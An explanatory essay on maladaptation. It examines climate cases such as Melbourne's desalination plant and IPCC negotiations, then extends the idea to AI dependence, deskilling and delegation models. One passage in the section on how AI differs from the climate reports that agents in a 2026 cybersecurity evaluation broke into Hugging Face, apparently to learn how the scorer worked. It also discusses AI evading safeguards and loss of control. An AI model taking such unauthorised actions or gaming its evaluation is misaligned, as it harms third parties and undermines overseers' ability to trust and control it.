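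Reckien and colleagues concede that equal weights may not suit a given place, that the distance from 1 to 2 may not equal the distance from 2 to 3, and that averages hide the circumstances in which a measure works. They would accept scores from officials, practitioners and residents who know the place, as well as from experts. The procedure is therefore more useful for examining a single project than for ranking types of measure. A planner learns more from a project's low score on one criterion than from its average. In Carbon Brief's *Gauging the success of climate change adaptation* (2023), the same team explains that insurance can move towards success if its designers deal with the harm to equity, and that safety nets can become maladaptive if they miss the people who most need them.

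### How common is it?

News reports often put the share of climate adaptation initiatives that may do harm at one-third. AFP's *'Maladaptation'* attributes the figure to a study, cited in the IPCC's 2022 report, of more than 300 initiatives for coping with climate change, a third of which "may have unintended and negative consequences". AFP does not name the study or say what it measured. It may be the collection of 319 studies in the IPCC's chapter on water, but AFP's wording does not confirm this. That collection sorts the results of water-related measures under five headings: economic and financial, water-related, ecological, social and institutional, and results for vulnerable people. The IPCC's map of the collection shows only cases with at least one positive outcome. If this is the source, the third describes published cases that had often done some good as well, and it is weak evidence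 about adaptation projects in general.

*The effects on public health of climate change adaptation responses*, a review of health research in low- and middle-income countries, gives a similar figure with a clearer origin. Thirty-one of its papers, nearly a third, reported some maladaptation linked to the measure they evaluated, and extra work for women was a frequent example. Nine studies in the review looked at deaths from all causes, and all nine found that the measures reduced them, although three found harm to health in some subgroups. The figure of nearly a third is the share of papers that mention a harmful side effect, not the share of measures that left people worse off overall.

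### Melbourne's desalination plant

Barnett and O'Neill tested their five types of maladaptation on a single decision. Melbourne had received below-average rain every year since 1996, and from March 2008 its reservoirs were on average less than 30% full. In 2007 the Premier of Victoria declared a water crisis and announced a desalination plant at Wonthaggi, which could make 150 gigalitres (billion litres) of drinking water a year, and the Sugarloaf pipeline, which would bring another 75 gigalitres from the north of the state. Writing in October 2009, before the plant had opened, Barnett and O'Neill found that the two projects showed all five types.

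For some years the plant's record seemed to prove them right. According to the Victorian Government, it delivered 23.9 gigalitres during commissioning in 2012 and then nothing until the financial year 2016–17. In 2015 it was another idle plant like Santa Barbara's. Then the orders grew. Pump Industry (2026) reports that the government bought 125 gigalitres in each of the three years from 2019–20, and that in April 2026 it ordered 150 gigalitres, the plant's full capacity, for 2026–27, after Melbourne's reservoirs had fallen from 78.6% full to 67.1% in a year. By June 2026 the plant had delivered 505 gigalitres since 2016–17, about a third of what it could have made in those ten years. This is slightly more than Melbourne uses in a year, since Barwon Water's *Victorian Desalination Plant order* puts 150 gigalitres at a third of the city's annual demand.

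How does each of the five charges look now?

Barnett and O'Neill expected that running the plant would emit more than 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. If emissions are proportional to output, the average over those ten years was closer to 300,000. The plant's supporters said new renewable power would cover its needs. Barnett and O'Neill replied that this power could have replaced dirtier electricity elsewhere. Their objection is still fair, though it applies to a smaller quantity of emissions than they feared.

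The burden on vulnerable people had two parts. The plant occupies thirteen sites of significance to the Bunurong Aboriginal community, who vehemently opposed it, and a later drought does not change that. The water company also expected to raise bills by about 11% a year from 2009 to 2013 to pay for both projects. South East Water's *Desal Water Order Balances Bills And Water Security* describes Melbourne's bills as among the lowest in Australia, but Barnett and O'Neill were comparing the plant with cheaper ways of supplying Melbourne, not comparing Melbourne with other cities.

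Their best argument was that the city had cheaper ways to get water. Treating wastewater to the highest standard and pumping it into the reservoirs would have supplied 42% more water than the plant and the pipeline together, at 60% of the cost. These figures come from a 2003 state paper, written four years before either project, so they compare one forecast with another. Later orders for desalinated water show that the city had a use for it, but not that desalination was the cheapest way to get water.

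The fourth charge was that the plant would weaken the habit of saving water. In 2026, Melbourne Water's *Desalinated water to continue to boost storages* still urged people to "make every drop count" and put the likelihood of restrictions the following summer at 20–49%. This appeal shows only that the water company thinks people could save more. Testing the charge would require figures for water use per person in Melbourne and in a similar city without such a plant.

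The last criticism was path dependence. The operating company has a 30-year contract to finance, build and run the plant, according to Blackridge Research's *Victorian Desalination Plant*, a market-research profile. The debt is fixed, but each year the government can order between nothing and 150 gigalitres of water, in set steps. A minister called large infrastructure that does not depend on rain "the only viable path forward", which is some sign of the narrowing that Barnett and O'Neill feared.

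The minister's remark comes from the Sentinel-Times article *Wonthaggi desalination plant delivers water to Melbourne ahead of schedule*, which also reports the government's main defence, that without the plant reservoirs would now be at critical levels and the city would face costly restrictions. Whether that is true depends on whether rain would have filled the dams in the spring of 2022 without the plant. If it would have, water the plant delivered before then makes no difference to today's levels, because the excess would have spilled. The plant's contribution is then only what it has delivered since, mainly the 50 gigalitres of 2025–26, about six weeks of the city's demand, and the first part of the new order. If the dams would have stayed well short of full, the contribution could be several times larger. Supporting or rebutting the government's claim requires a model of the reservoirs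 without the plant.

The plant's idle years don't settle whether it was maladaptive. Its official purpose was to keep reservoirs from reaching critical levels, so, like insurance, it should sometimes go unused. An order of 125 gigalitres added about $10 to the average household's bill in 2019–20, according to SBS's *Households pay for Vic desalination order*, but households also have to pay for the plant itself, in wet years as well as dry ones.

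Barnett and O'Neill's verdict therefore stands only in part. Their comparison with Santa Barbara is less convincing now, and their claim about household habits remains unproven. Their charge that Melbourne overpaid for the plant is plausible, but the evidence that the plant made the city more vulnerable to drought is weak. Under their definition, however, harm to another group is enough to make a measure maladaptive, and the Bunurong have a complaint that doesn't depend on rainfall.

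### Bad planning or bad politics?

Officially, Victoria's ministers order desalinated water on independent advice from the water companies, as the Premier of Victoria's *Desalinated Water Flowing To Melbourne And Geelong* (2026) repeats. After heavy rain, the state ordered only 15 gigalitres for 2022–23, then cancelled the order in September 2022, weeks before an election. According to The Daily Perspective's *Water Authority Warned Labor of Political Cost Before Cancelling Desalination Order* (2026), officials had warned internally that paying for desalinated water while dams overflowed was a political risk to the governing party. Full dams were a good reason to cancel in any case, but Granberg and Glover argued in *Adapting Australian Cities to Climate Change* (2011) that adaptation policy arises from politics and that scholars should study it that way.

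Shah and colleagues take this much further. They object that Schipper's 2020 overview, by naming poor planning as the primary cause of maladaptation, invites planners to keep correcting their own procedures. In their reading of earlier research, including *Adaptation interventions and their effect on vulnerability in developing countries* (Eriksen and colleagues, 2021), projects go wrong when planners reduce a complex problem to a technical fix, neglect social conditions, attach adaptation goals to existing development programmes, or measure success in ways that suit the powerful. Shah and colleagues accept that better planning has some value but doubt that it can do much while land, money and authority stay in the same hands, so they see avoiding maladaptation as a "political project" as well as a planning one.

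One of their examples is Greater Miami's resilience plan, which, unlike many others, took racial inequality into account, but did so to protect the local economy that had helped produce it. Another is crop and livestock insurance that pays out when an index, such as rainfall, passes a set threshold, whatever the farmer has actually lost. Under a rainfall index, a herder whose animals die of disease in a wet year receives no payout. Research among East African herders found that such insurance treated drought as the main danger and obscured others, including disease, pests and shortage of fodder.

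The case of the Ghanaian village supports their argument. The sea barriers had no engineering flaw, and a better design would have made the land even more attractive to the developer. Secure land rights might have saved the village, and only politics could have provided them. But the argument goes too far if it implies that maladaptation is inevitable in every unequal society. Reckien and colleagues found average scores from 1.0 to 3.2, and social safety nets did well in many of the same unequal countries where coastal defences did badly. The choice and design of a measure evidently matter even when the distribution of power does not change.

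### The IPCC's wording

Governments have a direct say in what is called maladaptive in the IPCC's reports, the world's standard reference on climate change. They approve each report's *Summary for Policymakers* line by line with the scientists who wrote it present, and the scientists can refuse changes that the underlying report does not support. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, which publishes records of environmental negotiations, described the 2022 session in its *Summary report, 14–27 February 2022* (2022).

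Migration was especially hard to classify. Outsiders had already mislabelled herders' movements during drought as maladaptive, and the draft summary listed migration among its examples of maladaptation. Mexico, supported by Saint Lucia and by Trinidad and Tobago, objected that migration was a way to survive rather than any kind of adaptation option. Trinidad and Tobago warned that calling it an option would send a very dangerous message. The United States proposed naming subsidised insurance instead. The final text omitted the references to migration and to irrigation from groundwater. The same journey can thus be judged a sensible routine, a mistake or a last resort, depending on who describes it.

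Seawalls stayed in the text, but with softer wording. China, supported by India, asked the authors to clarify the role of seawalls, since they are useful in the short term even if a much higher sea later forces people to leave. Japan asked the authors to say that seawalls "effectively" reduce impacts on people and property in the short term, and to delete a warning that trouble could come much earlier if the Antarctic ice sheet melted fast, an outcome the draft called unlikely. Japan argued that the text should match the chapter on cities in the full report. The authors accepted both of Japan's changes.

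The added word is fair, because a sound wall does keep out ordinary floods. The deletion matters more, because a town behind a wall has the least time to change its plans if melting is rapid. A reader deciding whether to build would want to know about that possibility even if it is unlikely.

Saudi Arabia wanted the summary to say that evidence of maladaptation had increased in "some" regions, not "many", and asked whether it was too deterministic to say that maladaptive responses create lock-ins. IISD records that neither comment changed the text. The approved summary still warns that measures aimed at short-term gains can leave behind infrastructure and institutions that are inflexible or expensive to change.

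## What would a maladaptive adjustment to AI look like?

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an early framework for adapting to AI, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) draw an explicit parallel with climate policy. They observe that most work on the dangers of advanced AI tries to change which capabilities developers build or who gets access to them, and they compare this with climate mitigation because it deals with the danger at its source. They argue for more of the counterpart to climate adaptation, which means adjusting other parts of society so that AI does less harm, "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse".

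One reason they give is that training AI models is getting cheaper. In 2020 the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a policy that relies on controlling developers has to cover smaller and smaller ones, and eventually perhaps individual citizens. People can also remove the safeguards from some models cheaply, and restricting a capability blocks its good uses as well as its bad ones.

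The framework divides the path from an AI capability to harm into five steps: development, diffusion (the capability becomes available to users), use, initial harm and wider damage. Adaptation acts on the last three. The paper's running example is spear phishing, which AI could automate and in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient. An avoidance measure makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for instance by making staff contact details difficult to find. A defence measure lowers the chance that the messages work once they arrive, for instance by training staff to recognise them. A remedial measure limits the damage once the criminal has got into the server, for instance by keeping some false documents on it.

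Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, where the harmful use is the growing reliance on AI itself. Institutions hand over decisions because AI looks cheaper or better, and nobody intends any harm. The systems then produce work and audit trails that people struggle to check on their own, so the institutions bring in AI auditors, and eventually no person can oversee important decisions. They suggest countermeasures including limits on automation in high-stakes roles, mandatory human approval, and government agencies with the power to remove a harmful AI decision-maker.

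For cyberterrorism, however, the same paper recommends AI-enhanced defence. A power company that puts an AI system in charge of its network security may therefore be adapting to one threat while increasing another. The paper does not discuss this overlap. It makes no claim about the merits of the measures it lists, and recommends that society monitor each one and then scale, change or drop it. That process could include checks for maladaptation, though the paper does not develop the idea. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the same authors, illustrates adaptation with flood defences and changes of crop. Flood defences are also the classic source of the levee effect, so the analogy raises the question of maladaptation too.

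### Related ideas in writing on AI

Nobody appears to have worked out in detail what maladaptation would mean for AI, but several writers come close. The nearest idea is "pathogenic vulnerability", a term from ethics for vulnerability caused or worsened by responses meant to reduce harm. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which discusses AI systems that behave like people, distinguishes it from the vulnerability that everyone has by being human and from the kind that circumstances such as poverty or bereavement produce. For example, a care service might give a lonely person a chatbot, and the person might see fewer friends as a result. The concept has the same causal structure as maladaptation, but it is mainly a tool for thinking about relationships of care, and it lacks the test used in climate policy, which compares a response with its alternatives.

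One contributor to *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, an essay collection from the research centre Imagining the Digital Future (2026), asks whether adaptation "expands human agency or quietly substitutes for it". A second expects "many small defaults that quietly reallocate agency" rather than a single rupture. A third, from the University of Oxford, accepts that people need to cope but warns that too much coping can erode moral clarity and action. The essays are invited opinions and contain little evidence, but all three contributors distinguish good adaptation from bad.

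Peter Søgaard Jørgensen and his colleagues apply to humanity the biological idea of an evolutionary trap, such as the reflex that draws insects to a lamp. *Evolutionary traps for humanity*, from the Swedish research programme GEDB, describes four phases: a new trajectory begins, it spreads around the world, the signs of damage stay hidden, and then trapping mechanisms set in. One of their examples is farming that relies on a few highly productive crops. According to ScienceAlert, their list of 14 traps includes "technological autonomy (including AI)", one of only two they did not consider advanced. That judgement dates from 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. An evolutionary trap need not begin as protection, so the idea is broader than maladaptation.

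*Notes from the other existential risk* compares the two fields directly but leaves out maladaptation. In it, a climate campaigner recalls that adaptation was for years "close to a dirty word" because it sounded like defeat, and urges people in AI safety not to repeat the mistake. This is good advice about whether to adapt, but it offers no way to tell a sound adaptation from a harmful one.

### A definition for AI

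Applying maladaptation to AI is therefore an inference from the climate literature that AI research has yet to test. Popular Science's *Why some climate change adaptations just make things worse* quotes the IPCC's 2014 definition, most of which still makes sense with "AI" in place of "climate". The definition's reference to lower welfare would be too broad, because any disappointing software purchase lowers somebody's welfare.

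A maladaptive adjustment to AI is a change that people or institutions make to reduce the harm they expect from AI, but that leaves them or others more vulnerable to AI, now or later, than the available alternatives would. To be vulnerable to AI is to be likely to suffer badly, and cope poorly, when an AI system fails, gives wrong answers, serves an attacker, or acts against the interests of the people who rely on it.

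Vulnerability in this sense is hard to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a country on its vulnerability to AI risks, its capacity to cope with a shock and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. For cyberattacks, the suggested indicators of vulnerability include national reliance on digital services, while those of long-term capacity include AI-driven threat prediction. A ministry that buys an AI security system could therefore raise its country's scores for both vulnerability and long-term capacity. Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia but did not attempt an overall score, partly because they had no baseline for adequate resilience. They also describe the method as an assessment at one point in time, so, like a verdict on a newly built levee, it can miss effects that develop later.

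*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reverses the framework by examining how companies that deploy AI agents affect everyone else's resilience. It argues that a widely used product adds to vulnerability because dependence on it becomes a background condition for future failures. It also acknowledges the objection that talk of resilience makes technology seem inevitable and leaves those downstream to "adjust". Shah and colleagues make a similar complaint about climate planning. A definition of maladaptation that considers only whether the hospital or the school chose badly would miss the decisions that left it with poor choices.

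### Three kinds of adjustment

Some people adopt AI because their rivals have. Others adopt it to cope with the volume or speed of work that AI has created, and still others restrict its use or prepare for its failures. These responses often overlap, but some fit the definition of adaptation better than others.

A translation agency might subscribe to an AI product because its competitors have begun using AI and cut their prices. The product is already on sale, so subscribing does not change diffusion in Bernardi and colleagues' sense and meets that part of their definition of adaptation. The definition also requires a reduction in the harm expected from AI. Subscribing protects the agency, but the customers it keeps would otherwise have gone to a competitor, so society is no safer, and agencies that still work without AI come under more pressure. The decision is therefore adaptation for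 the agency but, for society, simply the spread of AI. If the agency faced no threat and only wanted to save money, the decision would not be adaptation even for the agency and would resemble the hotel on the protective dunes.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, showing them each other's responses along the way. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and organisations added no new safeguards. With pragmatic safeguards, they put the chance at 10% or less. These figures are averages of opinion, and "competitive dynamics" was defined in terms of AI developers and states racing each other, so the figures are only indirect evidence about translation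 agencies.

The second kind of adjustment is easier to recognise as adaptation. A public fund that gives small grants to charities might receive 400 applications a year, and then 4,000 once applicants can draft them with AI. If its five staff use an AI system to rank them, they are responding to harm caused by other people's use of AI, which the fund can't control. But the fund could instead accept one application from each charity, shorten the form, or draw lots among eligible applicants, and in each case its staff would still read applications. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) points out that AI can enter a workplace faster than the organisation can revise how it governs the work. This difference in speed favours buying the tool, because the fund could start using it within days, while new rules for applicants might take a year to agree.

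Most of the measures Bernardi and colleagues have in mind are restrictions or preparations. A limit on who can obtain a model changes diffusion, so it is closer to mitigation. A limit on what people may use a model for is adaptation, and so is a hospital's plan for working without it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that institutions should keep reassessing which uses need restriction or adaptation rather than rely on a one-time certificate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested".

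### Carrying the five types across

Some of Barnett and O'Neill's five types of climate maladaptation fit AI better than others. The cases below are hypothetical, and several involve no adoption of AI, because restrictions on AI and preparations for it can also be maladaptive.

**Higher emissions.** The mechanism behind this type, in which protection makes the hazard worse, applies to AI better than the literal type does. Running AI uses electricity, but the resulting warming is not a harm from AI under the definition. Once charities learn that the grant fund ranks applications by machine, they have a reason to use AI to write more of them and to tailor them to the ranking system. The fund then receives still more applications and needs the system more. One fund contributes very little to this, much as one air conditioner contributes little to a heatwave.

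**A disproportionate burden on the most vulnerable.** Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could require new users to prove they are human, to keep out automated accounts. If the proof is a passport, a refugee without papers loses a way to reach family and find work. This fits this type of maladaptation well. It resembles the seawall in Kiribati that moved erosion to another part of the coast, according to Popular Science's *Why so many climate adaptation schemes fail*. But the rule may be unfair to the refugee without making them more vulnerable to AI. The example is stronger if scammers then use AI to target people who have had to move to less protected platforms.

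**High opportunity costs.** A school worried about AI-written essays could spend its spare money on detection software instead of supervised or oral exams that would have cost the same. The software might not work on next year's AI, but the exams would still be effective. This example fits as poorly as Melbourne's plant did, unless buying the software leaves the school unable to afford the exams.

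An adjustment can be maladaptive if it weakens the incentive to adapt. Popular Science reports that emergency aid and loans after the 2007–2009 drought gave Californian farmers less reason to prepare for a drier climate. Compensating victims of AI-generated voice scams could have a similar effect, depending on who pays. Victims need the money, but if taxpayers provide it, banks have less reason to delay suspicious transfers. Making the banks pay would strengthen that incentive.

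**Paths that limit later choices.** This type of maladaptation fits AI better than the others. A benefits agency might introduce an AI system to deal with a surge of AI-assisted claims, then close its district offices and let experienced caseworkers go. Reopening the offices would take years, so the agency would have given up a fallback option, unlike Santa Barbara, which kept its idle desalination plant. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, adds that whole sectors may come to rely on a few dominant foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products, and that these could become a single point of failure.

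The levee effect applies to AI too. A law might require a human official to approve every high-stakes decision that an AI system proposes. If approval makes people feel safe, agencies may hand over more kinds of decisions than they would have without the law. Each official then has more to approve and less time for each case, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that people tend to defer to automated advice anyway. The remedy, like zoning on a flood plain, would be to limit which decisions agencies may delegate.

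### The objection from electricity and medicine

Dependence alone does not make a measure maladaptive. Hospitals depend on electricity and can't treat many patients for long in a blackout. A person with type 1 diabetes dies without insulin, but insulin leaves the patient far better off than any alternative. Cars are a less comfortable example of the same point. Societies came to depend on them heavily, but *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to measures such as seat belts and speed limits.

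Some evidence suggests that AI also makes organisations more resilient. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026) cites research that found a positive relationship between firms' use of AI and their resilience, and other work in which AI investment helped firms through disruptions under the right organisational conditions. But the paper also says that using AI does not automatically increase resilience. A firm that uses AI to manage a supply crisis well may still struggle if it loses access to AI.

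*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the consequences of a failure in AI-dependent infrastructure depend on which functions it affects, how long it lasts and what alternatives exist. Electricity has good alternatives. A hospital's generator, for example, supplies the same thing as the grid, and if someone maintains it, it works as well after twenty years of reliable mains power as before. But the fallback for an AI system is often a person's skill, which the person may lose by not using it.

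A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose doctors misread 5% of scans when they work unaided and 3% when they work with an AI system. After some years of relying on it, they misread 8% if they have to work alone. The figures are invented, and how far such deskilling really happens is a separate question. If *a* is the share of the time that the system is available, adoption lowers the average error rate when

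$$a\,e_{\text{AI}} + (1-a)\,e_{\text{after}} < e_{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad a > \frac{e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}}}{e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{AI}}}$$

Here *e*<sub>before</sub> is the unaided error rate before adoption (5%), *e*<sub>AI</sub> is the rate with AI (3%) and *e*<sub>after</sub> is the unaided rate after deskilling (8%). The threshold is (8 − 5) / (8 − 3), or 60%. A system that is available 99% of the time gives an average error rate of 3.05%, well below 5%. If deskilling raised the unaided rate to 13% instead, the threshold would be 80%. If the AI system improved until its users misread only 1%, the threshold would fall to about 43%. So on average error alone, the objection holds by a wide margin for any reasonably dependable system.

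The timing of the assessment also matters, as it does for levees. In the first month after adoption, the doctors still misread only 5% when the system is down, so adoption can't raise the average error rate, however often the system fails. A trial that ended then would show only benefits.

### When the average misleads

The calculation gives every scan equal weight and treats outages as random. Both assumptions may be wrong. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 scans are routine and 10 come during emergencies, such as a major accident or a cyberattack. Misreading a routine scan does one unit of harm, and misreading an emergency scan does 100.

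| Situation | Average error | Harm from routine scans | Harm from emergency scans | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 49.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| AI fails at random, 1% of the time | 3.05% | 30.2 | 30.5 | 60.7 |
| AI fails in every emergency | 3.05% | 29.7 | 80 | 109.7 |

The last two rows have the same availability and average error, but one shows a large gain over working without AI and the other shows a loss. With these figures, adoption does net harm if the system fails in every emergency and an emergency error is more than 66 times as bad as a routine one. Doctors need an AI system most when something unusual is going on, just as households need air conditioning most when the grid is under the most strain.

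Outages and emergencies probably coincide more often than chance would suggest, for example because a cyberattack can cause both. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, also notes that designers build AI to handle normal variation, and that unexpected events and cascading failures often go beyond what it can represent. The system may then stay on during the emergency but give poor answers, and the table would count it as available. Bernardi and colleagues similarly note that AI decision-makers may sometimes decide much worse than people would "even if they seem better on average".

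An average failure rate across many users can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether they fail at the same time. If twenty hospitals use different systems and each fails 1% of the time, the others can usually take the patients of the one that fails, but if all twenty use the same system, they fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls this common-mode failure and distinguishes it from a disruption that spreads from one service to the next. It also cautions that even a widespread failure would not be an existential catastrophe unless something also kept people from recovering. The more modest concern is that a region could lose all its scan-reading at once even though every hospital's own figures look excellent.

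The 8% could also change, since people who practise lose less skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates human capability on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability settled at 0.127 when highly capable AI was always available, and at 0.346, about 2.7 times as high, when AI was unavailable for a quarter of the time. The benefit of practice is built into the model's equations, so the result does not prove that practice helps. The size of the improvement also ranged from 1.2-fold to 11-fold depending on the assumptions.

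Suppose the hospital switches the system off for a quarter of routine scans so that staff can practise reading them unaided, and this keeps their unaided error rate at 6% instead of 8%. The average error rate rises to about 3.8%, so a manager who looked only at the average would cancel the practice. But if the system still fails in every emergency, total harm falls from 109.7 to 97.1, slightly below the 99.5 without AI. Judged "relative to alternatives", adopting AI with no practice would be maladaptive in this example, even if the hospital's error rate had never been lower.

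### Where AI differs from the climate

With AI, the protective measure and the hazard can be the same technology, whereas a seawall does not strengthen the storm it protects against. Gandhi and colleagues observe that AI offers safeguards against threats to which it may itself contribute. An attacker's system and a defender's may therefore share a weakness, and spending on protective AI helps pay for the next generation of models. The closest climate parallel is air conditioning, which protects people from heat but produces emissions and waste heat. Defensive AI may still be worthwhile, but any assessment of it has to count its contribution to the hazard as well as its benefit.

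The sea is likely to keep rising, so most seawalls will probably be tested to their limits eventually. A dependable AI system, by contrast, may never be withdrawn and might keep improving. The missing skills would then matter no more than the lost skill of trimming an oil lamp, but people would still be vulnerable to whoever controls the system. Its owner can raise the price or change how it behaves, and customers who can't do without it are in a poor position to refuse. Error rates don't measure this kind of dependence. In the extreme case, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence even though nothing has broken down.

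An AI system may also act on aims of its own, so people have to consider whether it will look for a way round their safeguards, which a town building a levee doesn't have to ask about a river. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), society may become vulnerable to losing control because people give an advanced system wide permissions in a setting where mistakes are dangerous, or because the system itself brings the situation about. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. *Notes from the other existential risk* mentions a common reply, that this was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. That limits how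 far the incident applies to ordinary products, but the agents still took harmful steps that nobody had authorised.

The climate campaigner adds two more differences between climate change and AI. First, greenhouse gases have billions of emitters, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so it may be easier to reduce the danger at its source. If so, more adjustments would count as maladaptive, because reducing the danger would be a better alternative. Bernardi and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as the number of developers grows. Second, the benefits promised from AI, such as a cure for cancer, are larger than those promised from fossil fuels, which makes restraint harder to defend.

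Harm from AI is also harder to trace because, as Bernardi and colleagues note, AI often causes it far more indirectly than smoking or greenhouse gases do. Ding and colleagues could measure the levee effect because satellites and aircraft record new buildings, but no similar record exists of the decisions an office has handed over to AI.

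## Does relying on AI erode the ability to work without it?

The hospital example assumed that doctors who rely on an AI system lose some of their unaided skill, but the size of the loss was invented. Evidence on how much skill people lose is limited and mostly covers months rather than years. A mathematical model published in 2026 can't replace that evidence, but it shows what would have to be true for a decline to last, and therefore what researchers would need to measure.

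### A model of skill and reliance

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, imagine a learner who faces a long run of similar tasks, does some alone and hands the rest to an AI system. At any moment, the learner's skill, θ, is how well they can be expected to do a task alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible. Their delegation, *p*, is the share of tasks they hand over. The AI's skill, θ*ₐ*, is measured on the same scale.

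Both quantities change over time, and each affects the other:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\,p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\,p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

In the first equation, the tasks a learner does alone, a share of 1 − *p*, raise skill, with a stronger effect when there is more left to learn. The delegated tasks lower skill towards zero through forgetting, at a strength set by Δ. The factor in front, θ(1 − θ), keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows the change near either end.

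The second equation describes how the learner's habit of delegating to the AI changes. Huang and Vishnoi measure the expected loss of quality on a task as the square of the distance from perfect skill, so the loss is (1 − θ)² when the learner works alone and (1 − θ*ₐ*)² when the AI does the task. The learner delegates more if the AI's loss is smaller and less if it is larger, and the constant κ sets how fast habits respond. The learner follows whichever method has been giving better results, without considering how this affects their skill.

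### Two learners who start almost alike

Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the model with θ*ₐ* = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2. Two learners could both start with a skill of 0.4, slightly below the AI's, with the lighter user delegating 20% of tasks at first and the heavier user 30%. For the lighter user, the bracket in the first equation is 0.8 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32. For the heavier user it is 0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.18, so this learner improves at little more than half the speed. Both delegate more over time because the AI's loss on a task (0.25) is lower than theirs (0.36).

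Solving the equations numerically gives the following paths. The unit of time is arbitrary and could stand for a month or a year.

| Time | Skill with no AI | Lighter user's skill | Lighter user's delegation | Heavier user's skill | Heavier user's delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.43 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 19% | 0.35 | 65% |
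| 10 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.11 | over 99% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.92 | almost none | 0.04 | almost all |

Around time 2, the lighter user's skill matches the AI's. After that they do better work alone, so they delegate less, practice more and improve further. The heavier user never catches up with the AI. Their skill peaks at about 0.43, when they are delegating roughly 40% of tasks and forgetting starts to outpace practice. As their skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, so they delegate more and practice less.

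A boundary separates the starting points that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. With these settings, the boundary for a learner who starts at a skill of 0.4 is at about 24% delegation. Two such learners who start at 23% and 25% delegation will also end up far apart, although it takes them longer. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary never falls as initial skill rises, so beginners are the most vulnerable, and even modest delegation can put them on the low-skill side. They also prove that heavy enough reliance can put a highly skilled person on that side.

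The split depends on the learners adjusting how much they delegate in response to results. If they kept delegation fixed at 20% and 30%, their skills would settle at 0.67 and 0.54, a modest gap. Ordinary forgetting is enough to lower skill, but similar starting points lead to opposite outcomes only when skill and habit affect each other.

Delegating helps the heavier user at first, when their average loss across all tasks is 0.327, compared with 0.36 for someone with the same skill and no AI. That advantage disappears before time 1. By time 10 the heavier user's loss is 0.25, the same as the AI's, while the loss of the person without AI has fallen to about 0.01.

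### Why a better AI can make things worse

Suppose the AI has a skill of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and nothing else changes. The lighter user, who did well before, now ends up with no skill. The proof is short. At the point where a learner's skill equals the AI's, the boundary sits at

$$p = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\,\theta_a}$$

The boundary is 33% with θ*ₐ* = 0.5 and 18% with θ*ₐ* = 0.7. It is never higher for a less skilled learner, so in the second case it is at most 18% for someone who starts at 0.4, which is below the 20% at which the lighter user starts.

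This is because the learner has to become better than the AI before they begin to delegate less. A learner who starts at 0.4 has to improve by 0.1 to match an AI with a skill of 0.5, but by 0.3 to match one with a skill of 0.7, and they keep delegating more and practising less until they surpass it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, raising the AI's skill either leaves the boundary where it is or lowers it, which widens the range of starting points that end in low skill.

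The problem also stays hidden for longer when the AI is better. An AI user can stay ahead only until a similar person without AI would have reached the AI's skill level. For someone whose skill starts at 0.4, that takes about 0.7 time units if the AI's skill is 0.5, about 2.9 if it is 0.7 and about 10.9 if it is 0.9.

How much a learner delegates depends on how good they believe the AI to be, so someone who thinks an AI of skill 0.5 has a skill of 0.7 will delegate as if it did. The lighter user would then lose their skill by relying on a system that produces mediocre work.

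These results depend on the strong assumption that a person who practises alone will eventually become perfect, which guarantees that working without AI is better in the long run than relying on any imperfect AI. Many people level off well short of perfection, and if a person's ceiling is below the AI's skill, delegating everything may give better work indefinitely. Even within the model, the loss in quality shrinks as the AI improves. Someone who has delegated everything has an average loss of 0.25 with an AI of skill 0.5 and only 0.01 with an AI of skill 0.9. With a very capable AI, more people therefore lose skill but their everyday work suffers less, and the lost skill matters mainly when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

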